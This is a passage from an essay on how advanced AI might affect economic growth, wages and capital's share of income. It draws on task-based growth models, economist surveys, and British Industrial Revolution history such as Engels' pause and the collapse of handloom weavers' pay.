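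Old equipment should also be less of an obstacle for AI. Firms can use AI over the computers and networks they already have, without first tearing down a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has removed one bottleneck, but they think it has sped up the spread of AI only slightly. Firms do have to replace old software and procedures, and AI can help with both. Barr reports that AI tools halved the time taken by a Federal Reserve project to update hundreds of databases.

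Copying could speed up adoption more. Britain electrified its factories faster than the United States after the First World War partly because it could learn from mistakes others had already made. Once one company has found a way to run its accounts department with AI agents, others could buy the same system as software. New companies could also organize themselves around AI from the start and take business from older ones that can't adapt, as in Barr's scenario of rapid change.

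Whether a lack of skills will delay AI's effects is harder to judge. Current AI needs people who know enough to catch its errors, and Frey worries that firms will stop training such people. Advanced AI would by definition do nearly all of that checking itself, so a shortage of experts would matter much less. Rules could still require a person to check the work. A federal judge in Texas already makes lawyers certify that they have checked any text that AI drafted.

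AI cannot rewrite laws by itself, settle who pays when something goes wrong, or finish a five-year drug trial in a week. Someone also has to build the chip factories and power stations, and the rising price of memory chips suggests that demand already exceeds supply. But large construction projects need not take as long as steam engines did. Britain opened its first major steam railway in 1830, and by 1855 its railways were worth 30 percent of a year's GDP.

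The old delays are therefore more of an upper estimate for AI than a forecast. AI could plausibly spread through office work faster than computers did, while hospitals, courts and construction change at a pace closer to the old one.

### Why a small effect today settles little

Suppose AI adds 0.05 percentage points to growth this year. If its contribution doubles every ten years, it will reach 0.8 points after 40 years, about twice steam's largest contribution. If it doubles every year, it will reach 1.6 points after five years and more than 25 after nine. Next year the two paths will differ by less than 0.05 points. No productivity statistic can detect a difference that small, and Frey's two measures of the same economy differ by 1.6 points.

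The small effect is evidence against the prediction that the AI of 2025 would already have transformed the economy. It is only weak evidence about advanced AI, because most firms barely use the systems they have and people still check much of the output. The evidence would be stronger if AI did most of the work in many firms, with little human checking, and productivity growth still hadn't risen after several years.

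## Can a few unautomated tasks hold growth back?

American income per person has grown at close to 2 percent a year since the 1870s, through every wave of new technology, and is now roughly twenty times what it was then. Jones attributes this steady rate to weak links, necessary tasks that nobody has automated and that therefore limit total output. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

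Kremer built a model of this kind in 1993 and named it after the rubber O-ring seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* draws on a related idea from the economist William Baumol, that the essential things we are worst at improving may limit overall growth.

Computing is a good example of how unautomated tasks can hold growth back. Firms now use computers everywhere, yet income from computing is less than 5 percent of American output because prices fell so fast. Software alone is about 2 percent of GDP, and Jones estimates that an infinite supply of it would make the country just 2 percent richer.

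Weak links can therefore explain why a huge improvement in one input need not transform the economy, but not why growth stayed so close to 2 percent. The same reasoning would fit an economy that grew at 1 percent or 4 percent.

### What is free work worth?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write total output as

Y = Z × (sum of αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, αᵢ is the task's importance and Z is general productivity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti assume that it is below 1, which makes the exponent on Yᵢ negative. If machines make the output of one task infinite, that task's term shrinks to zero, but the other terms remain and total output stays finite.

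Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of all costs become free and unlimited. If everyone else stays in their old job, the equation implies that output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If the displaced workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs as before. The multiple is then

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

The simplest case is σ = 0, where production uses tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle uses wheels and frames. Imagine 100 workers spread evenly over ten tasks, and machines that take over five of the tasks for free. If the 50 displaced workers stop working, output doesn't rise, because the other five tasks are still done at the old rate. If they retrain, each remaining task has 20 workers instead of ten, and output doubles. If machines take over nine tasks, all 100 workers can do the last one, and output rises tenfold.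 Over ten years, a doubling means growth of 7.2 percent a year, and a tenfold rise means 26 percent.

The table shows how easier substitution changes the result, with the extra growth per year over a decade in brackets.

| Elasticity (σ) | Half of work free, nobody moves | Half of work free, workers move | 90% of work free, nobody moves | 90% of work free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (0%) | 2 (7.2%) | 1 (0%) | 10 (26%) |
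| 0.2 | 1.2 (1.7%) | 2.4 (9.1%) | 1.8 (5.9%) | 18 (33%) |
| 0.5 | 2 (7.2%) | 4 (15%) | 10 (26%) | 100 (58%) |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, the multiple has no limit.

Whether displaced workers move to other work matters as much as the elasticity does. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. That matches the table's figure for an elasticity of 0.2 when no workers move. If they all found other work, output would rise by 138 percent at the same elasticity. The low figure is more plausible for the first few years after a sudden change, and the high one for later decades. Jones's software example seems to use different assumptions, since free software would add only 0.5 percent to GDP at an elasticity of 0.2 with no workers moving.

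Weak links also affect when growth speeds up. Suppose tasks come in fixed proportions, workers move freely between them, and machines take over another 2 percent of the original work every year. Output grows by 2 percent in the first year, by about 4 percent a year at the halfway point, and by 25 percent in the year when the automated share goes from 90 to 92 percent. Someone watching the first half of this process could easily conclude that the remaining human tasks would keep growth modest permanently.

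If some tasks are never automated, they will limit output, but the limit may be very high. With 5 percent of today's work left for people, output could still rise twentyfold, which is more than eleven years of growth at 30 percent a year. A few such tasks would eventually end a period of explosive growth, but they would not prevent it.

Adding workers helps only with tasks where more people can produce more. AI will not create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist points out, and hiring more doctors doesn't shorten a five-year drug trial. A necessary input that cannot expand at all can hold back output even if it accounts for a tiny share of costs today.

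### Projecting the old pace of automation

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, almost all growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew several percentage points a year faster than people's, so the gain came from moving tasks from people to machines.

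They then run the model forward and find that if automation continues along its historical path, output in 2040 is only 4 percent higher than it would have been with steady growth. In the January 2026 draft, the gain reaches only 19 percent by 2060. In the model, growth eventually explodes if machines take over every task, but falls back to the slow rate at which people improve if a small set of tasks stays human. The two scenarios look almost the same for the next 75 years.

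Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, and they warn that better data could change the results.

A larger problem is that the slow result assumes that automation continues at its old pace. Jones also simulates faster automation in a scenario called "Moore's Law everywhere", after the rapid improvement of computer chips. Growth then reaches as much as 13 percent, even though the model still has weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates this to 2040 and argues that growth will be at least 30 percent by then, because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

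Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the dispute largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. That explains part of it, but Jones's simulations range from 4 percent more output in 2040 to 13 percent growth a year while keeping weak links. Much of the difference comes from how fast machines improve and take over tasks, and history is a poor guide to that speed if advanced AI arrives.

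### How a model reaches 15 percent growth by 2030

Jones also coauthored, with Korinek, the Anthropic Institute's model, which allows much faster change. Korinek and colleagues divide work into tasks, and tasks into single instances, such as reviewing one contract. A worker or a machine performs each instance, and AI can assist or replace the worker. In the model, AI directly affects only management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Displaced workers have to look for jobs elsewhere, and some stay unemployed for a while.

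The three scenarios use the same equations with different inputs.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
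| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Capital stock in 2030, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent mainly because AI spreads fast. Korinek and colleagues' starting figures imply that people used AI for about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026, and the share rises to 30 percent in three and a half years. Firms also build far more equipment, and by a rough calculation this extra capital raises output by about 24 percent. Higher productivity raises it by another 13 percent, while unemployment offsets part of the gain.

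In Korinek and colleagues' model, new inventions contribute almost nothing. The stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI, because research still depends on physical tasks and discoveries take years to accumulate. They think this figure is probably too low, since the model does not let new ideas speed up automation.

AI raises GDP by 32 percent in this model while doing less than a third of all work, whereas free cognitive labor added only 19 percent in Jones's example. The gain is larger here because the elasticity is higher, some workers change jobs, and the capital stock grows.

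The 15 percent growth would probably not last. It comes from AI spreading quickly through office work, and growth would slow as less office work remained to automate, unless robots could automate other work. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the model shows what 15 percent growth would require, not how likely it is.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas set five conditions for double-digit growth, the first of which is fast automation across the whole economy. The slow adoption of earlier technologies supports their doubts about speed. But growth reaches 15 percent in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario without automating physical work, so automation doesn't have to reach the whole economy. It still has to be fast, because the same 32 percent gain spread over 15 years would add less than 2 points a year to growth.

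For rapid growth to last, people must also keep spending heavily on what machines produce. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects them to spend more on a "relational sector", where the human provider is part of what the customer pays for. This would slow growth because a sector's contribution to GDP growth depends on its share of spending. Suppose automated goods account for half of all spending, their relative price falls by 30 percent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else is 0.5. If the output of everything else stays the same, people buy about 20 percent more automated goods each year, which at first adds 10 percentage points to annual growth. After ten years, these goods account for only 14 percent of spending and add less than 3 points. Total output has still risen by about 70 percent by then, so a boom can happen even if the shift in spending later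 ends it.

Moll and Imas also ask whether anyone would buy the extra output and whether firms would invest enough to produce it. A shortage of buyers is not inevitable, because all output is somebody's income. If most of that income goes to the owners of machines, they can spend it or invest it in more machines.

Investment is a more serious uncertainty. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the difference between those rates depends entirely on how saving responds. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in the price of renting capital. GDP in 2030 would be 21 percent above the path without AI if the stock rose by only 1 percent, and 43 percent above it if firms could rent any amount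 of capital at an unchanged price.

AI companies are already investing as if they expected a boom. Wachter and Wachter (2026) study this spending in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a moderate scenario, based on AI firms' investment plans, with a boom of about 5 percentage points. The estimate depends on strong assumptions about market power and the probability of a boom. It also reflects only what the companies expect, and they could be wrong.

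Another condition is that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value. Jones shares this concern, because breaking one link can stop a whole chain, and someone could use AI to hack the financial system. However, a single attack mostly lowers the level of output rather than its growth rate. Attacks would have to permanently destroy more than 4 percent of output every year to keep growth below 10 percent in an economy that would otherwise grow by 15 percent a year. Fear of attacks might slow growth more than the attacks themselves if it led firms or governments to delay using AI.

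The last condition, explosive technical progress from automated research, is unnecessary here, as it is under full automation, because ideas contribute almost nothing to the extreme scenario's 15 percent growth. Automated research would matter more for keeping growth that high after AI had spread through existing jobs.

Speed and investment therefore matter most for a short boom. Both would have to change a lot within a few years, which is a good reason to doubt double-digit growth by the early 2030s, though a weaker one for the 2040s. Moll's bet against 15 percent growth by 2033 concerns the earlier period, and growth in the extreme scenario would only just exceed 15 percent. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), the economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against growth that fast, which would be fair if the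 chance were 20 percent.

### One formula, two forecasts

Acemoglu's forecast is about a tenth of Aghion and Bunel's. Both use the same formula, and the MIT Stone Center compares their four inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
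| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The biggest disagreement is about how much work AI can affect. Raising that share alone from 20 to 60 percent would triple Acemoglu's result to about 2 percent. AI Frontiers traces Acemoglu's low figure to a distinction between easy tasks, where anyone can check the answer, and hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person. On this view, AI can only imitate average human performance on hard tasks because they lack a clear measure of success. Displaced workers then move into health care, teaching and skilled trades, where AI helps little.

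This is a coherent argument about limited AI, but advanced AI could by definition do most of the hard tasks too.

The formula also stops working as automation becomes complete. If AI could affect every task and all of them were worth automating, productivity would rise by 23 percent over ten years with Aghion and Bunel's other inputs, or about 2 percent a year. The result is so small because the formula counts the savings from doing today's work more cheaply but leaves out the extra output from building more machine workers, which is the main source of rapid growth in models of full automation. Even for limited AI, the productivity gain is smaller than the GDP gain because it leaves out extra investment. Potlogea and Ho put Acemoglu's forecast for the GDP gain at less than 2 percent over the decade.

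### What do economists expect, and why?

In the survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the 69 economists and 401 members of the public both had a median forecast of 2.5 percent growth a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect somewhat less, at 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. Under rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast for 2050 was 3.5 percent, with 80 percent ranges running from 1 to 7 percent.

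Their reasons relied heavily on history. They pointed out that double-digit growth has no precedent, and that productivity gains came decades after electricity, cars and personal computers spread. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars and the years it takes to build power stations. Some made a version of the weak-link argument, that human labor would remain a bottleneck in parts of the economy.

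Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may disagree because of their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. The economists' reliance on precedent fits this explanation.

Many people's beliefs about AI may imply faster growth than they would forecast if asked for a number. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put the answers into their model, the median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, about twice what the public forecast directly in the other survey. The comparison is loose, because the two surveys covered different people at different times, and Korinek and colleagues chose the rest of the model's inputs.

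The 3.5 percent forecast may not fit the scenario the economists were given. In the rapid case, by 2030 AI outperforms every software engineer, can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. The survey counts an ability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenario therefore describes something close to advanced AI twenty years before the date of the forecast.

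The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that annual growth of 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050. In the fixed-proportions example, output would rise by that much if machines took over only 20 percent of all work for free. If growth would otherwise be 1.7 percent, the official long-run forecast, machines would have to take over about a third of the work to raise it to 3.5 percent. If they did 90 percent of the work for free by 2050, they would add about 10 percentage points to annual growth, which is above the top of the economists' range.

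Three things could reconcile the forecast with the scenario. Survey respondents were told that regulation or social norms could delay the use of AI. The economists also expect the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62.6 to 55 percent, which would lower annual growth by about half a percentage point. Finally, Jones and Tonetti show that automating a task adds nothing to productivity when the machine costs as much as the worker, so the gains come only as machines get cheaper afterwards.

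For 3.5 percent to be right, machines that could already do most work in 2030 would have to spend two decades being expensive, restricted, or limited by shortages that extra workers could not relieve. That is possible, but past growth rates are weak evidence for it. The survey is better evidence of how much economists trust the historical trend than of how fast an economy with advanced AI would grow.

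## What happened to workers when machines spread?

Industrialization took decades to raise British workers' pay by much. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

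In Allen's account, the owners of capital took most of the gains during the pause. Their share of national income rose from about 20 percent in the late 18th century to over 40 percent in the middle of the 19th, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent. Labor's share fell from about 60 percent to around half, then recovered by 1900. The episode is now a standard warning about AI, but historians disagree about how much of it happened.

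### Did wages lag behind output?

Historians mostly agree on how much money British workers earned, but they disagree about prices, and therefore about what the money was worth. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found that output per worker rose by 39 percent, not 46, on Allen's own method. Crafts also traced the 12 percent figure for real wage growth to the economic historian Charles Feinstein's price index, whereas Allen's index gives 18 percent.

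| Measure | Rise from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, newer estimate | 38% |
| Real pay, Feinstein's prices | 12% |
| Real pay, Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real pay, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real pay, Clark | 47% |
| Pay relative to the price of all British output, Crafts | 44% |

Gregory Clark's figure is so high partly because of how he priced bread. Bread and flour took up about 30 percent of a working family's budget. Clark calculated the price of bread from the price of wheat because he thought the quality of bread had declined, while Allen used recorded prices for a standard loaf whose quality the law defined. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) prefer Allen's index, with good reason, since Clark cites no direct evidence that the bread got worse. Between 1815 and 1851, real wages rose by 25 percent on Allen's index and 51 percent on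 Clark's.

Daily wages don't show how many days people worked, so Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimated workers' incomes from the pay of those hired by the year. In *Unreal wages?*, they conclude that income estimates based on daily wages are too low for the Industrial Revolution. But if people earned more by working more days, they gave up leisure for part of the gain.

Crafts's main objection concerns cotton cloth. The price of cloth fell quickly and Britain exported much of it, so British products became cheaper relative to the food and housing that workers bought. A mill owner compares wages with the price of cloth, while a worker compares them with the price of bread. Wages could therefore lag behind output when measured in bread, without employers keeping a larger share of their sales. The labor share depends on the mill owner's comparison:

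labor share = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

Calculated this way, labor's share rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 59 percent in 1840. Capital's share grew from 17 percent in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 to 8.5 percent. Allen's own later work, based on tables of income by social class, puts labor's share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. The evidence that workers' living standards grew slowly is therefore much better than the evidence that a large share of income shifted from workers to capitalists.

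Living standards grew slowly partly because productivity did. Output per worker rose by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830. Population growth also tripled. Crafts calculates that under earlier conditions this would have cut real wages by about 25 percent by 1820, but they rose by about 12 percent between 1770 and 1820. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* adds that wages grew at least as fast during the pause as in the half century before it, and that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860.

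*Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the pause is no reason to fear AI, because there was little new output for anyone to capture. This does weaken the pause as a warning. But advanced AI could raise output quickly, and Britain's record before 1840 doesn't show how workers fare when that happens, so the pause isn't grounds for reassurance either.

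### The weavers' boom and collapse

National averages don't show what happened to particular trades. Cotton manufacturers mechanized spinning before weaving. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 18th century and about 300 hours by 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it into cloth on handlooms. Weaving became the bottleneck, and weavers' weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820.

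Handloom weavers' pay collapsed in the early nineteenth century. In the series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, weavers earned 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830, while cotton factory workers earned around 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820. The weavers' real earnings more than halved between 1806 and 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated that their weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

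Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but their figures suggest that it was not the main cause before 1820. Factories employed only 11,000 weavers that year, and pay for weaving muslin in Bolton had begun to fall soon after 1800, when almost nobody used power looms. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820, so competition among them probably caused much of the early fall in pay. The power loom then made recovery impossible. By the mid-1820s, a boy tending two power looms could produce up to 15 times as much as a weaver at home. Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833, and by 1850 only about 40,000 handloom weavers remained.

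Most weavers stayed in the trade long after their pay collapsed. Lancashire offered little other work before the 1820s, and the factories preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Many weavers also refused to give up setting their own hours. In 1862, cotton factories employed 452,000 people, far more than handloom weaving ever had, but this was more than 40 years after the collapse in pay.

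The weavers' decline may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book withdrawing that claim. He also wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work that labor does, there would be no demand for labor.

Many women had already lost their livelihoods to mechanization. Benjamin Schneider's working paper *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* estimates that hand spinning employed up to 20 percent of women and children around 1770. His *A historical episode of job destroying technology* reports on 1,563 parishes that answered an official survey in the early 1830s. In 34 percent of them women had little or only irregular work, and in 14 percent they had none. These figures count against an older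 view, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, that the growing cotton trade soon absorbed the displaced spinners. The survey came half a century after the spinning machines, so other changes also affected the answers, though several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. Wage averages leave out the women who had no work.

### Why pay rose in the end

Allen argues that machines and workers were complements, so each became more valuable when there was more of the other. New methods made each worker as productive as several had been, which created a shortage of equipment, buildings and housing. The shortage raised profits. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits while workers saved almost nothing, so higher profits increased investment, from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By the mid-1800s, capital had caught up with what the new methods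 required, and wages began to rise with productivity.

Allen tested this with a growth model fitted to the division of income in 1770 and 1860. The model reproduced the timing of the pause and the recovery, though Allen had built in neither. When Allen removed population growth, the pause disappeared, because investors no longer had to equip so many additional workers. However, Allen assumed that labor's share of income fell by ten percentage points between 1770 and 1860. If Crafts is right that it hardly changed, Allen explained a shift that mostly did not happen, and the model's estimate of how strongly machines and workers complemented each other is less reliable.

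Acemoglu and Johnson give more weight to new tasks. Railways and heavy industry created design, repair, maintenance and clerical jobs that had hardly existed before. Acemoglu and Johnson date the spread of such tasks to after about 1850, but it may have started earlier. Crafts cites estimates that lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6 percent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846.

Some accounts partly credit the spread of voting rights and trade unions for ending Britain's 50-year pause in wage growth. The Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (2026) argues there is little reason to expect wages today to follow the same path, because early industrial Britain had no universal suffrage, legal unions or modern welfare state. That is a fair objection to predicting another 50-year pause. But unions get much of their power from the threat to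 stop work, which would matter little if machines could do the work instead.

Investment also raises wages in the way Allen describes only if people are needed to work with the machines. New tasks help workers only while people do them better or more cheaply than machines, and advanced AI could by definition do nearly all new tasks too. The forces that ended the pause would therefore help workers during partial automation but might not during full automation.

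### What happened to the horses

Horses also benefited from partial automation, until engines could do their remaining work. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Clark puts the peak number of working horses in England at 3.25 million in 1901. Railways had long since taken over long-distance transport, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled wagons over short distances. Once engines could do those jobs too, the number of working horses dropped, falling below 2 million by 1924. Clark notes that there was always a wage at which the horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

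Even if people will always find work because machines cannot be everywhere at once, there is no guarantee of what that work will pay. If a machine can do the same job for a dollar an hour, employers have no reason to pay a person much more, and a dollar an hour may not cover food and rent.

The comparison with horses works less well for other aspects of people's lives. Horse numbers fell largely because owners stopped breeding them, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. People can also learn new trades, although this would help less if machines could do those trades too. More importantly, people, unlike horses, can own shares in the companies that make the machines and can vote for pensions. What happened to horses therefore shows that work can lose its value, but not that people without valuable work must become poor. Whether they do depends on what they own and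 on whether they keep enough political power to claim a share of the output.

### How capital's share depends on substitution

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of machines, buildings and other assets. If two inputs, capital K and labor L, have a constant elasticity of substitution σ and competitive markets pay each for what it adds to output, then

capital share ÷ labor share = c × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

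where c is a constant that depends on the technology. Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent, a ratio of 0.667, and then capital per worker doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio halves to 0.333 and capital's share falls to 25 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises to 0.943 and capital's share rises to about 49 percent.

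| Elasticity | Capital's share after doubling | Rise in output per worker | Rise in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 56% |
| 1 | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 49% | 36% | 17% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 57% | 40% | 0% |

In this formula, extra capital never lowers workers' pay as long as the technology stays fixed. When machines can easily substitute for workers, pay still rises, but workers gain less than owners do and their share of income shrinks. Wages fall only if something else changes, such as machines taking over tasks that people used to do, which would alter c and possibly σ.

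### Could capital end up with nearly everything?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was below 1 in the past and would rise above 1 under full automation. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when the rich built more machines, there were too few workers to use them, so each machine earned less and wages rose. If robots could operate the machines, a shortage of workers would no longer limit inequality in this way.

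A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017 found that capital does not easily replace labor in the American economy. Inventors are also said to have mostly tried to save labor, which makes sense if labor is the scarce input. This is good evidence about the past, but every estimate comes from an economy where people did most of the work that machines could not. None measured how easily capital would replace labor under full automation, so the argument about the future depends on what the machines could do.

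Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to owners of capital to approach 100 percent. Wealth is much more unequal than income. On the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent own no stocks. If all income came from wealth, income would become at least as unequal as wealth is now, exceeding the highest income score on record, 0.63 for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel allow that wages could still be very high in absolute terms.

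They also think poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment and methods made their underused workers much more productive. If machines did not need workers, a country with many workers would have no such advantage. Average incomes in different countries would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country's people owned at the start. Oil or minerals could help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income. Poor countries could still become richer in absolute terms if automated production made goods cheap enough.

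Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. If machines and workers are not perfect substitutes, the share can reach 100 percent only if capital keeps growing relative to labor without limit. People will keep investing only if the return covers their machines' loss in value plus a reward for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better models replace it, and savers might want another 3 percent. The return would then have to stay above 33 percent however many machines there were. If it fell below that, capital's share might stop rising at 70 or 80 percent.

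Albrecht is right that easy substitution is not enough to eliminate labor's share, but a required return of 33 percent exaggerates the obstacle. Machines become obsolete quickly only while new ones are getting better or cheaper, and then the amount of work machines do can keep growing even if spending on them does not. If progress stopped, most of the obsolescence would stop too. Albrecht's example puts physical wear at about 5 percent, so the required return would drop to about 8 percent.

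A smaller labor share does not necessarily mean lower pay. If labor's share fell from 60 to 20 percent while output tripled, workers as a group would earn the same as before. Albrecht's middle case, with labor's share at 20 or 30 percent, could therefore mean either hardship or comfort for workers, depending on how much output grows.

### Is AI already taking jobs?

American data do not yet show AI taking many jobs, and Carollo and colleagues found only small and mixed effects on employment. For earlier digital technology, which has a longer record, Acemoglu and Johnson cite evidence that robots, automated equipment and office software reduced the earnings and employment of people who had specialized in the tasks that machines took over. The real wages of less educated Americans have also fallen significantly since 1980, though automation may not be the only cause.

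Much of this evidence comes from Acemoglu's own research, and Acemoglu and Johnson accept that the debate about it is not settled. If the evidence holds, automation can lower the pay of particular groups even in a country with voting rights, legal unions and public welfare, which early industrial Britain mostly lacked.

To separate AI's effect on hiring from other influences, such as interest rates, researchers would have to compare similar jobs that differ in how much of the work AI can do. They would also have to count people who never got hired, since layoff figures miss them. Strong pay in a partly automated job would not rule out later losses. Handloom weavers' wages peaked in 1805, when machines had taken over spinning but not yet weaving.

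## Do property rights survive population growth and new technology?

If people's work loses its value, most of them will need income from property, or from a government that can tax it. Several writers find history reassuring. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that lawmakers in 1780 did not expect companies with billions of customers, yet the American government still governs Apple. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, accepts that property law differed between the Roman Republic, Song China and 18th-century Britain, but argues that every working complex economy has depended on secure property. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, credit markets and democracy with getting humanity through industrialization, electrification and the digital revolution, and expect them to cope with AI too.

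These examples mostly concern whether property rights survive as an institution. Someone who hopes to live on shares after losing a job also needs their own holdings to survive.

Patel's example also depends on the government needing people as its power base. A commenter under the post objects that the government has always had this need, because labor's share of income has held up for more than a century. Advanced AI would end that need, so history since 1780 is a poor test on its own. Older cases vary more, because population, technology and the value of labor all changed a great deal.

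### What is property for?

In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi gives two reasons why property is useful, though neither explains why property rights change. Property lets people coordinate, so nobody has to go door to door each evening looking for an empty house. It also rewards effort, since a restaurant owner who keeps the profit tries harder than a manager on a fixed salary.

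*Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (Demsetz 1967) gives the standard economic explanation of how property rights arise. People create a property right when the gain from exclusive control exceeds the cost of agreeing on the right and guarding it. The main example is the Montagnais, who hunted around Quebec. A Jesuit missionary who spent the winter of 1633–34 with them recorded no private land. Europeans then began buying furs on a large scale. By 1723 hunters were marking territories with crests cut into trees, and by the middle of the century the territories were fairly stable.

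Suppose a family could get 20 extra pelts a year by guarding a territory for ten days and sparing some of the animals there. If a pelt is worth a quarter of a day's work, the extra pelts are worth only five days' work, which is less than the guarding takes. If traders quadruple the price, the same pelts are worth 20 days' work, and guarding becomes worthwhile. On the southwestern plains, the animals roamed too widely to guard and had less commercial value, and similar rights did not develop.

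The economist Ester Boserup gave population a similar role in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965). Where land is plentiful, farmers clear a patch of forest, crop it for a year or two and move on, so a family needs only a general right to farm somewhere. As population grows, farmers return to the same plots sooner and put more work into them, which makes claims to particular plots worth defending.

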